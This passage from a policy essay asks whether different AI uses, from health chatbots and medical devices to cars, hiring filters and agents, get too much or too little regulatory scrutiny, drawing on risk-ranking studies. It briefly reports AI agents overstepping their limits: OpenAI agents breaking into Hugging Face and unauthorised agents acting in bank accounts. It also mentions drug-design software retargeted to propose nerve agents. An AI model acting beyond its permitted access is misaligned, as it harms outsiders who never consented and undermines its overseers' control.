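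Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. The row on radon is a reason not to explain too much by fear of radiation. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and causes lung cancer, but it drew little public concern and little official effort.

The rankings were informed guesses. For example, the agency had good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and had to guess whether hundreds of others were as bad. The experts also ranked only the risks, not the cost of reducing them. Morgenstern suspected that the first steps against a neglected problem would be cost-effective, but his office had not done that analysis.

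He blamed laws and habits as well as public opinion. The EPA administered nine major statutes, many with detailed goals and deadlines, and Congress did not accept more important work elsewhere as an excuse for missing one. Established programmes had staff to defend them and data to justify more spending, while new problems had neither. Each year managers argued over small increases and cuts and left most of the budget unexamined. This path dependence would have kept priorities out of line with risk even if the public had agreed with the experts.

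According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, the EPA's outside scientific advisers also found in *Reducing Risk* (1990) that the agency's funding followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments.

### British tests of rival explanations

In *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (1999), Hood, Rothstein and colleagues tested whether British government did only the minimum needed, stepping in where people could not easily find out about a risk, avoid it or sue over it. This differs from following present risk, since a large risk that people can easily avoid would get little regulation. The researchers compared this prediction with what the state did about radon in homes, dangerous dogs in public places, pesticide residues in food and water, and benzene in the air.

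Only the rules on dogs fitted the hypothesis, and they fitted it only roughly. In the other cases the state did more than the hypothesis predicted in some respects and less in others. Public and media opinion and the best-organised interest groups also shaped the rules, sometimes in opposite directions.

The Dangerous Dogs Act shows how hard it can be to separate past injury from present need. Parliament passed it in 1991 after a run of widely reported attacks, and British critics often cite it as a law made in a panic. Yet people can't easily research or avoid the risk from a stranger's dog in a park, so the minimal hypothesis also calls for the state to act. The law may meet a real need even if it is badly written.

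Hood, Rothstein and Robert Baldwin extended the comparison to nine regimes in their 2001 book *The Government of Risk*, adding subjects such as road accidents and reoffending by convicted paedophiles. According to *Brief book review* (2019), a summary on the blog Regulatory Frontlines, they found no uniform approach even within one country. In a separate paper on six British regimes, Hood and Rothstein found that only half had faced strong pressure to become more open, and that the organisations' responses suggested a concern with avoiding blame. A regulator trying to avoid blame has reason to care more about harm that people can trace to its decisions than about harm that shows up only in statistics.

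Nine cases are enough to show that an explanation fails in at least one case, but too few to measure how much each influence contributes. These comparisons also include past injuries only indirectly, as one of the things that can change public opinion.

### Strict rules hide the risk they prevent

The EPA's experts ranked the risks that remained with existing controls in place. Morgenstern noted that industrial water pollution might rank low because the agency had put so much effort into controlling it, and that it would get worse if the effort stopped.

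The difficulty affects any comparison of oversight with recorded harm. Suppose a regulator knows exactly how many people each of three products would kill without rules, and sets the strictest rules for the most dangerous one. The numbers are invented.

| Product | Deaths a year without rules | Oversight | Share of deaths prevented | Deaths a year on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Approval before sale | 95% | 50 |
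| B | 400 | Self-certification | 75% | 100 |
| C | 150 | Liability only | 0% | 150 |

The regulator's priorities are right, but a researcher who had only the last column would conclude that they were backwards, with the strictest rules for the safest product.

Suppose instead that product A would have killed only 60 people a year without the approval requirement, so the requirement prevents ten deaths a year. There are still 50 recorded deaths a year. Dropping the requirement would cause 950 more deaths a year in the first version but only ten more in this one, where the requirement may well be excessive.

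The clean record of certified flight software has the same two possible explanations. The DO-178C standard may have prevented many crashes, or careful engineers might have prevented them anyway, so the low accident rate doesn't prove that the rules are good.

Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by comparing places with different rules, comparing the same place before and after a change, or counting how often a safeguard had to act. Fuses that kept blowing on the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine revealed a dangerous software fault that did not show up in its injury record. Morgenstern used a comparison over time to argue that waste sites looked low-risk even before anyone had put much effort into controlling them. Tengs and colleagues relied on analyses that estimate what would happen without each measure. That is the right quantity to estimate, but nobody can observe it, so the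 estimates are open to dispute.

### Gatekeepers for the new, standards for the old

Peter Huber argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that the age of a hazard matters more than its victims, because Congress regulates old and new risks by different procedures. For an old hazard, an agency sets standards, but business continues until the agency has gathered enough evidence to act, and the law usually limits the costs the agency may impose. For a new hazard, the agency screens the product, and the company must prove it safe, pay for the tests and bear the cost of delay.

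Two of his examples concern standards for old hazards set by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit on benzene because the agency had not shown a significant risk. In 1981 the Court upheld its limit on cotton dust. The agency estimated that about 15% of textile workers would still get a lung disease under that limit, but a stricter one would have cost the industry too much. The FDA, by contrast, can keep a new food additive off the market if its maker has not proved it safe.

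Huber thought the reason was political. Firms and customers defend a product they already have, but the people a blocked product would have helped never find out what they missed. He warned that strict screening of a new product could make life more dangerous by keeping a worse old one in use.

Some AI rules fit his account well. The EU's high-risk duties will apply to software that filters job applicants, but not to a recruiter with the same biases. The AI Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when its duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. In the United States, a medical device with no suitable predecessor has to go through the more demanding De Novo route.

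Other cases go against Huber. Chatbots were among the newest consumer products of the decade, yet no regulator screened them before release. Huber noted that the United States sets standards for cars but screens aircraft, and driverless cars, though new, get the same looser treatment as other cars. His distinction fits legal categories better than technologies. Regulators screen AI when it enters a field where screening is already required.

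Huber's political explanation fits the evidence better than his general rule. ChatGPT gained so many users so quickly that, by the time legislators turned to it, it already had the kind of constituency that Huber thought protected old hazards.

Marchant (2008), in *Lessons for New Technologies*, extended the argument to new fields including genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and AI. He pointed out that both the United States and the EU strictly regulated crops genetically engineered to resist weedkiller, but not crops that had gained a similar trait when breeders used chemicals or radiation to cause mutations. He predicted that a single injury could halt a whole new technology. The deaths linked to driverless cars and chatbots have not halted AI, although Uber's and Cruise's driverless-car programmes suffered badly.

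Huber published in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute and Marchant through the Mercatus Center, both of which favour lighter regulation. Huber and Marchant chose examples that illustrate a double standard, and neither measured how common it is.

### Availability cascades

The match between the EPA's effort and public opinion doesn't explain why the public feared some hazards so much more than others. One cause is what psychologists call the availability heuristic, in which people judge a risk partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, observes that people worry a good deal about the dangers of flying but pay little attention to those of heat waves. He adds that people tend to think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

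In 1999 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how this can spread through a society, in what they called an availability cascade:

1. An event gives people a vivid example of a danger.
2. People who know little about the subject take other people's concern as evidence that the danger is real.
3. Some who have doubts keep quiet, because they don't want to seem ignorant or heartless.
4. The growing talk makes the example easier still to remember, and more people become concerned.

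Campaigners, companies or officials can start this process on purpose. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where chemicals leaked from an old dump in the late 1970s. They argued that the alarm there was greater than the evidence of harm to residents' health justified. Congress created the Superfund programme for abandoned waste sites in 1980. In 1987, the EPA's experts listed Superfund as an area where the agency's effort was high but the risk was relatively medium or low.

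A cascade can also collapse, as in Marchant's account of Magic Nano, a German bathroom cleaner. Dozens of users complained of breathing injuries, and several went to hospital. Newspapers around the world reported the dangers of nanotechnology, and some groups demanded a moratorium. Days later the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, and the attention vanished. The injuries had not changed, so in this case the public responded more to the nanotechnology label than to the harm.

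Defenders of public opinion reply that public alarm can convey information experts lack, including what people value. The EPA's ranking deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar, or fairly distributed. A family can reasonably object more to a leaking dump that somebody else put beside their house than to a larger risk they chose.

The other kind is about facts. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) refers to "citizen experts", who know about a technology's harms because they have suffered them, for instance through a faulty automated decision on a benefit claim. The Therac-25's first patients had burns while the manufacturer was insisting that its machine could not have caused them.

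A true belief can spread in the same way as a false one, so the theory of cascades does not settle whether a particular alarm is mistaken. Reports are most informative when people make them independently, before hearing of each other's cases, and least informative when thousands repeat one story. The alarm over companion chatbots is somewhere in between, since it rests largely on a few much-repeated deaths, but the families produced written conversations that others could read. The EPA figures are similarly ambiguous, because a regulator would have matched the polls whether it listened to informed citizens or gave in to a panic.

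### Incidents, tweets and news coverage of AI

Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, gives a less cynical reason why rules follow accidents. Complex technology behaves in ways that nobody can predict, and companies keep its workings secret, so an accident may be the first chance for outsiders to learn what can go wrong. He bases this on a review of research on cars, aviation and other industries. For example, he traces the language tests that the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced for pilots and air traffic controllers in 2008 to the study of accidents.

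Lupo examined three public databases of AI incidents, with 430 cases, 871 cases and 2,052 reports, and compared incidents with the draft EU AI Act and ethical guidelines on AI. The databases can't show which AI uses are most dangerous. Volunteers submit the entries from media coverage, so uses that interest journalists look riskier, and the entries include near misses. There is also no count of users, so incident rates can't be calculated. The histories he reviewed are also limited because they cover industries in which accidents did lead to rules. He presents the same pattern as plausible for AI, and his firmest conclusion is that governments should collect better data.

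Schiff studied an earlier stage, the attention of politicians. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Software sorted them by whether they discussed AI's ethical and social effects, its economic promise or competition with other countries. He then used time-series models to test whether changes in one group's attention came before changes in another's.

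Public discussion of AI in general and of economic innovation predicted later attention to AI in Congress, but public discussion of ethics and social harm did not. This fits poorly with the theory that victims drive oversight through public outrage, especially since the period included the Uber death in Arizona. Part of the explanation may be that politicians did not need the public to raise the subject, since about 28% of tweets from Congress mentioned ethical issues, compared with 5% of public tweets.

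Schiff warns that his methods can provide little evidence about cause. Twitter users do not represent the public well, and members of Congress together posted only about 41 relevant tweets a month. Tweeting about an issue is also very different from passing a law on it. The data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how the public's influence changed after millions of people had used the technology.

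An informal analysis posted online looks more directly at regulation. It combines news reports from GDELT, a worldwide database of coverage, with Google search figures and a hand-made list of regulatory events on AI and nuclear energy from 2015 to 2025. Regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 a month to one a month after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The rise coincided with the largest spike in searches and the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the period. Searches predicted favourable coverage (p = 0.006, very unlikely by chance), but coverage did not predict searches (p = 0.905).

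Rules multiplied while the news was unusually good, which would be unexpected if regulators responded mainly to alarming news. Novelty or present risk could explain the rise, as with the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The tests of whether public attention leads to regulation were inconclusive because everything rose together. The rate of 0.15 events a month before ChatGPT also amounts to only about 14 events in nearly eight years, and the list counts a minor measure the same as a major law.

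The speed of governments' responses after ChatGPT's launch suggests that existing legal powers helped more than a draft law. Italy used data protection law to restrict ChatGPT about 120 days after the launch. China's rules on generative AI, which built on earlier rules for algorithms, took effect after 258 days. The US president's executive order came after 334 days and relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The EU took 373 days to agree on its AI Act, although its legislators had been working on the proposal since 2021.

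### What the evidence can establish about cause

None of these studies measured strict oversight, meaning legal duties that apply before a product is sold. The EPA compared risk with its own effort, Tengs and colleagues used costs, and Schiff used tweets. An agency can spend heavily on cleaning up waste without approving any product, and strict approval rules for companies can cost the government little. The studies are good evidence that officials' priorities often differ from experts' estimates of risk, but they do not show whether legislators write the strictest rules for the wrong products.

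To show that injuries cause strict rules, researchers would need a list of injuries, including those that changed nothing, as well as a list of rules. Histories usually start with a rule and look back for the injuries that led to it. Even with a complete list, the dates alone could not show whether a rule was a response to past harm or to present risk, because an injury is also evidence of danger.

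The state laws on companion chatbots offer a better test. News of Sewell Setzer's death reached all fifty states, but only twelve had passed such laws by September 2026. The death may explain when those twelve acted, but it cannot explain why they acted and the others had not. Researchers could look for an explanation in differences between the states, such as whether a bill already existed, how well campaigners had organised, and how many local jobs depended on AI companies.

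## Which AI uses get too much scrutiny and which too little

How the current rules arose doesn't settle whether they fit current risk. A fair way to check is to take two AI uses that do similar work under different rules and compare their risk, both with current oversight and without it. For most uses, at least one of these figures is missing, so some conclusions depend on assumptions, and for a few uses no conclusion is possible.

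### Why incident counts are a poor substitute

The number of entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does not measure danger. The monitor listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards by late October 2026. Software gathers them from news reports, and AI writes the explanations of why each one qualifies. The entries for 22 October include hackers' use of an AI tool against hundreds of organisations, but also job cuts at Barclays, a Goldman Sachs forecast of unemployment, a demonstration of a strong humanoid robot, and Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres.

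A stricter list would not solve the problem because, as Abraham and colleagues explain, a rising count can result from more danger, more users or more journalists.

### Recalls of cleared medical devices

Of the two health uses, cleared devices have better records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its database of recalls, which are cases where a maker corrects or withdraws a product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) followed nearly the same devices from authorisation until August 2024.

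| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Effect of missing clinical evidence | 2.8 times the odds of recall (range 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the rate of recall (range 0.84 to 3.52) |

The 60 devices in the earlier study had 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with an AI's judgement. They are in the count because the FDA's list includes whole machines as well as programs. Lee and colleagues also found that early recalls were about twice as common among AI devices as among 510(k) devices in general.

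The two studies give different estimates of how much clinical evidence matters. Both estimates are in the same direction, but the later study's range includes 1, so its data are compatible with no effect.

Recalls are also an imperfect guide to harm. A maker may recall a device for a fault that hurt nobody, and a program can miss tumours for years without a recall. For 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, the FDA's adverse event database held 489 reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These numbers are low, but hospitals and manufacturers report only some of what goes wrong. The FDA's device list does not show how many patients each device reaches, so nobody can turn the reports into a rate.

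### What health chatbots do and how often they are wrong

A general chatbot will do much of what the FDA would review if a medical device did it. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were decision tools without FDA authorisation and must not direct treatment, then described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment every time, and Llama-3 did so in 52% of its answers. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance did not lower the overall rates.

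Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, so their test shows that the models act like medical devices, not that they are dangerous. Their judgement looks generous in one case, where Llama-3 suggested aspirin for a stroke, because aspirin can make a stroke worse if it is caused by bleeding.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week turn to ChatGPT with health questions, up from 230 million in January. The company's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million asked every day.

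Estimates of how often AI systems give unsafe answers to medical questions differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 AI systems on 100 cases based on doctors' requests for specialist advice. Depending on the system, following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. These questions were harder than most patients ask, and the graders counted a recommendation as severely harmful only if three physicians agreed.

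Small differences in the product or the user also matter. In *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood tested 1,500 medical versions of ChatGPT set up by outside developers and found low factual accuracy in 25% to 30% of them. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) reports on 1,272 conversations with 14 models. Of the answers that were strong for a well-informed user, 22.6% got worse when the user expressed mistaken beliefs about treatment.

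Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the tool played down 52% of true emergencies and exaggerated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. The 52% figure is the most quoted. In one example, the tool advised a patient who needed emergency care to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

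Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, showed how fragile this figure is. It comes from only four of the cases, two of severe asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The original test also made the model choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four cases to six other leading models:

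| How the model received the case and answered | Emergencies played down |
|---|---|
| Original wording, forced choice of a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, forced choice of a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

Every free answer that counted as a failure told the patient to see a doctor the same day. That is a much smaller error than sending an emergency patient home, but it could still be fatal in a severe asthma attack. The study did not include ChatGPT Health, which was not available in the researchers' region.

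Tests on models alone also miss what happens when people use them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a chatbot or a source of their choice. The chatbots alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without chatbots.

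All three chatbots in that experiment are now old. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated its newer model's answers above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time. It also says that the share of health answers with a suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, which matters because, with a billion health messages a week, even one serious error per 100,000 would mean 10,000 a week.

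### How the verdict moves with the assumptions

An unsafe answer does harm only if it concerns something serious and the person acts on it when they would otherwise have done better. The table follows these steps for the United States, where the FDA's rules apply and where an assumed sixth of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users live. The 3% comes from the best system in Wu and colleagues' test, and the 5% and 13% are the two ends of the range in the physicians' evaluation. The other shares are assumptions.

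| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who ask in a year | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Share with a serious problem that advice could affect | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of those who get an unsafe answer | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Share of those who act on it and would otherwise have done better | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| People seriously harmed in a year | 150 | 2,250 | 65,000 |

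If cleared software reads 30 million American scans a year, the middle shares give an estimate of 1,350 people harmed a year with FDA review in place. The last step in this calculation is the share of cases in which the program misleads a radiologist who would have been right alone.

A fair comparison needs the number without review. The recall studies allow a rough estimate, assuming devices without clinical evidence perform as all devices would without review. Multiplying the number with review by 1.39 gives about 1,900 people a year, and multiplying it by 2.8 gives about 3,800.

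If the low estimate for chatbots is right, they do a small fraction of the harm that unreviewed devices would do, and the lighter treatment is correct. In the middle case the two risks are about equal, yet only the devices need clearance. In the high case chatbots are at least 17 times as dangerous. The break-even point is about one serious harm a year for every 13,000 to 26,000 users.

The figure for devices is no more certain. If cleared software read only 5 million scans, its risk without review would fall to between 300 and 650 people a year, and chatbots would look like they get too little scrutiny in both the middle and the high case.

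The most important unknown is what people would do without the chatbot. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of Wu and colleagues' cases, a higher rate than following any of the AI systems' advice. A flawed chatbot may be the safest choice available to someone who cannot see a doctor, but a reassuring answer could be deadly if it stops someone from going to hospital.

One family sued OpenAI over their son's overdose, alleging that ChatGPT gave him false information about drugs. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said he had used an earlier version that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. In July 2026 another filing sought a court order blocking OpenAI's health product, which the company opened to American users the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day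 after lawsuit* (2026). ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, named chatbot misuse the top health technology hazard of 2026.

Health chatbots probably get too little scrutiny. They are at least as risky as devices across much of the plausible range, and they face no check before release. A good trial could overturn this conclusion by showing that people make decisions at least as well with a current chatbot as without one.

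### Two kinds of software for doctors

The same comparison is possible within hospitals, between text assistants that doctors can use without FDA review and image software that needs clearance.

Text assistants help doctors on average. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI than without it. Even with AI, they did worse than leading models did alone, partly because they left out good advice the AI had given them.

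More than 80% of the severe errors AI systems made were omissions, such as failing to suggest a crucial test. The exemption for text assistants relies on doctors being able to review the basis for each recommendation, but they have nothing to review when the assistant leaves one out. Text assistants therefore seem to get too little scrutiny, because the safeguard is weakest against the most common type of severe error.

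Some medical imaging software seems to get too much scrutiny by comparison. If a program that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's queue misses a bleed, the scan waits about as long as it would have without the program, and the radiologist still reads it. The miss does little harm unless radiologists become less careful when the program raises no alarm. The case for reviewing a program that marks tumours is stronger because it has more influence over what the radiologist sees.

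### Aircraft and cars

Nobody can measure the failure rate of AI that flies an airliner, because regulators have not let any airline use it for that. The airlines' association IATA counted about 40 million flights in 2024, which is roughly 90 million hours in the air, and seven fatal accidents. If every airliner depended on a neural network that failed catastrophically once in a million hours, those failures would cause about 90 crashes a year. At the official limit of one failure in a billion hours, there would be one crash every 11 years.

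Roads are far more dangerous than airlines. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. The collision that killed 67 people over Washington in January 2025 was the first American airline disaster on that scale since 2009.

Whether AI in cars needs stricter rules than AI in aircraft depends partly on what it replaces. A neural network in a cockpit would replace pilots and conventional software that almost never fail, while a driverless car replaces a less reliable human driver. If driverless cars were half as deadly as human drivers, moving a tenth of American driving to them would save nearly 2,000 lives a year. Approval as slow as an airliner's could lead to more deaths than it prevented, so part of the difference between car and aircraft regulation makes sense, even though Congress did not design it for AI.

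The evidence on cars depends on the product. Driver assistance software steers while a person is supposed to watch the road. By April 2024, the federal road safety agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had misused Tesla's Autopilot in a way the company could have foreseen. No federal official tests such systems before sale, and owners can use them on most roads. This looks like too little oversight, although a fair judgement needs the crash rate of similar cars without the system.

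Driverless taxis have a better record. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. By the company's own calculation, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Deaths are harder to compare. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about 1.5 deaths over that distance, and a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer deaths. One company's record is also weak evidence about a competitor's software. It is not yet clear how safe driverless taxis are as a class.

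### Drug submissions and molecule design

The FDA's present approach to AI that drug companies use to support applications seems about right. An error in the AI could affect everybody who later takes the drug, and without oversight a company could replace part of a trial with a model that nobody had checked. The company usually has other evidence too, and the FDA asks for more proof when the AI's influence is large and a mistake would be serious.

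Software that proposes new molecules does not go through this review, which is reasonable for patients, but someone might use it to design a poison. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported changing their drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

Whether software that can design toxic chemicals needs strict oversight depends on what stops poisoners now. If the main obstacle is making the chemical, controls on ingredients and equipment provide most of the protection, and rules on software would mainly burden drug researchers. If the main obstacle is knowing which chemical to make, design software removes it. The published evidence does not settle which is true.

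### Hiring filters and companion chatbots

Hiring filters will face strict duties in the EU from December 2027, while companion chatbots will not. A filter can affect everyone who applies to a large employer, and its failures are hard to observe. A single rejection is usually reversible, but if many employers buy the same program, the same people may be rejected every time. Without the new duties, ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but applicants would struggle to use it.

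When a biased hiring filter rejects a qualified applicant, another usually gets the job, so total employment hardly changes. Counting lost jobs therefore misses the wrong, which is in who gets rejected and why. Compared with other decisions that affect people's rights, the EU's treatment of hiring seems about right, but its omission of tenant-screening software seems harder to justify.

Companion chatbots can contribute to deaths. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. People also use general chatbots as companions. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have got help because the chatbot urged them to.

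The product categories also overlap, because a companion chatbot can be used as a health chatbot. According to Cooley (2026), a complaint against Character.AI alleges that a character, Emilie, claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fabricated Pennsylvania licence number.

Most places oversee AI companions too little. Nobody knows how likely a companion is to make a vulnerable person worse, but many people use them and the possible harm includes death. Removing the few rules that exist would leave lawsuits as the only check. The judgment that oversight is too light could change if a long-term study found that users fared no worse than similar people who did not use companions.

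### Software agents

Software agents are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as making payments or writing code. According to an entry in the OECD's monitor, JPMorgan, Bank of America and other American banks restricted unauthorised agents they found acting in customers' accounts. The entry gives no example of a customer who lost money. Nobody publishes how many tasks agents attempt and how often they exceed their instructions, so there is not enough evidence to judge whether agents on sale get too much or too little scrutiny.

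The case for more scrutiny is clearer for agents that companies use only internally. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people put at risk were not customers and had not consented. One break-in is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the safeguards failed badly at a leading company.

Companies discover dangerous behaviour by testing agents internally, and a slow approval process could delay that work. That is a reason to choose the form of oversight carefully, but it does not justify leaving outsiders with almost no way to check whether the tests are secure.

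### A verdict for each use

Each use is judged to get too much or too little scrutiny relative to other uses of similar risk. These judgments are more reliable for uses at the extremes than for those in the middle.

| Use | Scrutiny now | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared software that finds disease on scans | About right | Evidence that unreviewed software performs just as well |
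| Cleared software that only sorts a radiologist's queue | Too much | Evidence that radiologists miss more when it raises no alarm |
| Text assistants for doctors | Too little | A study in real clinics in which doctors notice what the AI omits |
| Health chatbots for the public | Too little | A trial in which users of current chatbots decide at least as well as other people |
| AI that controls aircraft | About right | A reliable way to measure very rare failures |
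| Driver assistance in cars | Too little | Fewer deaths per mile than in similar cars without it |
| Driverless taxis | Not decidable | Deaths per mile for each company over several hundred million miles |
| AI evidence in drug submissions | About right | A harmful drug that reached patients because of a model's error |
| AI that designs molecules | Not decidable | Knowing whether design or manufacture stops poisoners |
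| Hiring filters in the EU | About right, once the duties apply | Evidence that certified filters discriminate as much as others |
| Companion chatbots | Too little | A long study in which users fare no worse than similar non-users |
| Agents on sale | Not decidable | Counts of tasks and of unauthorised actions |
| Agents inside AI companies | Too little | Outside inspections that show the safeguards hold |

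There is less evidence that some AI uses get too much scrutiny than that others get too little. This may be because regulators rarely over-regulate AI, or because the harm that strict rules prevent goes unseen.

### Is strict review too weak where it exists?

Some researchers would reject the idea that FDA-cleared AI devices face strict oversight. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that a team at MIT linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three had been studied for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

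This criticism is largely right. Testing a program on old scans shows whether it finds tumours, but patients benefit only if radiologists use it well. The experiment with 1,298 people shows how large the gap between a program's accuracy and its users' accuracy can be, though those participants, unlike radiologists, were untrained.

But clearance may still be useful. The MIT team acknowledged that the FDA also collects evidence it does not publish. Trials that measure deaths need many patients and years of follow-up, which would be excessive for software that sorts a queue. If clearance is weak, the verdicts change only a little. Devices would be less heavily regulated than they appear, so the gap between them and chatbots would be smaller, though chatbots would still face no review. Some tumour-finding programs might move from "about right" to "too little".

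### Can rights and deaths share one scale?

Another objection is that some wrongs should not be weighed against other harms. Rejecting someone because of her ethnicity wrongs her even if people are no worse off overall. It is not obvious that any number of such rejections equals one death, and a government that tried to set a number might use it to excuse discrimination whenever the calculated benefits were large enough.

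The objection rules out any single ranking of all AI uses. The verdict on hiring filters therefore rests on a comparison with tenant screening and other decisions about people's rights, not with X-ray software. For the same reason, the table cannot show whether the EU should have spent its effort on hiring before companion chatbots.

Harms of the same kind can still be compared. A discriminatory program that screens ten million applicants wrongs more people than one that screens a thousand, and a rejection that an applicant can appeal is less serious than one they never learn about. Article 7 of the EU AI Act takes this approach, using criteria such as scale and reversibility but no common unit for measuring harm.

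Rights can be a reason for looser rules as well as stricter ones. A person who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing symptom is exercising a freedom to seek information, and a ban would remove that freedom even if it prevented some deaths. Legislators have to weigh such claims openly, and they can use an estimate of present risk to work out how many people each choice would affect.

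## How regulators can correct for inherited priorities

To correct these mismatches, regulators would add duties for some AI uses, such as health chatbots, and drop duties for others, such as software that sorts a radiologist's queue. They can do this without waiting for an injury by collecting evidence of near misses, deciding which products to cover based on how they affect people, ranking risks at regular intervals, and reviewing old rules by a set date. Aviation, medical device and nuclear regulators have tried versions of most of these methods, with mixed results.

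### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

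The FAA then paid NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. It chose NASA because the space agency neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends in an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and combine it with other reports of the same event. They may phone the reporter with questions.
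3. If it describes a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. They remove everything that identifies the reporter, destroy the original, and put the most useful reports in a public database.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for accidentally breaking a rule if they told NASA within ten days, the breach involved no crime or accident, and they have no other violation in the past five years.

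The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months and has issued over 8,150 alerts. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that crews might miss in bad weather. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

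NASA can only pass on a warning, and warnings went unheeded before the collision that killed 67 people over Washington in January 2025. Investigators counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near Reagan National Airport from October 2021 to December 2024, about one for every 62 airline take-offs and landings (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the figures came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal.

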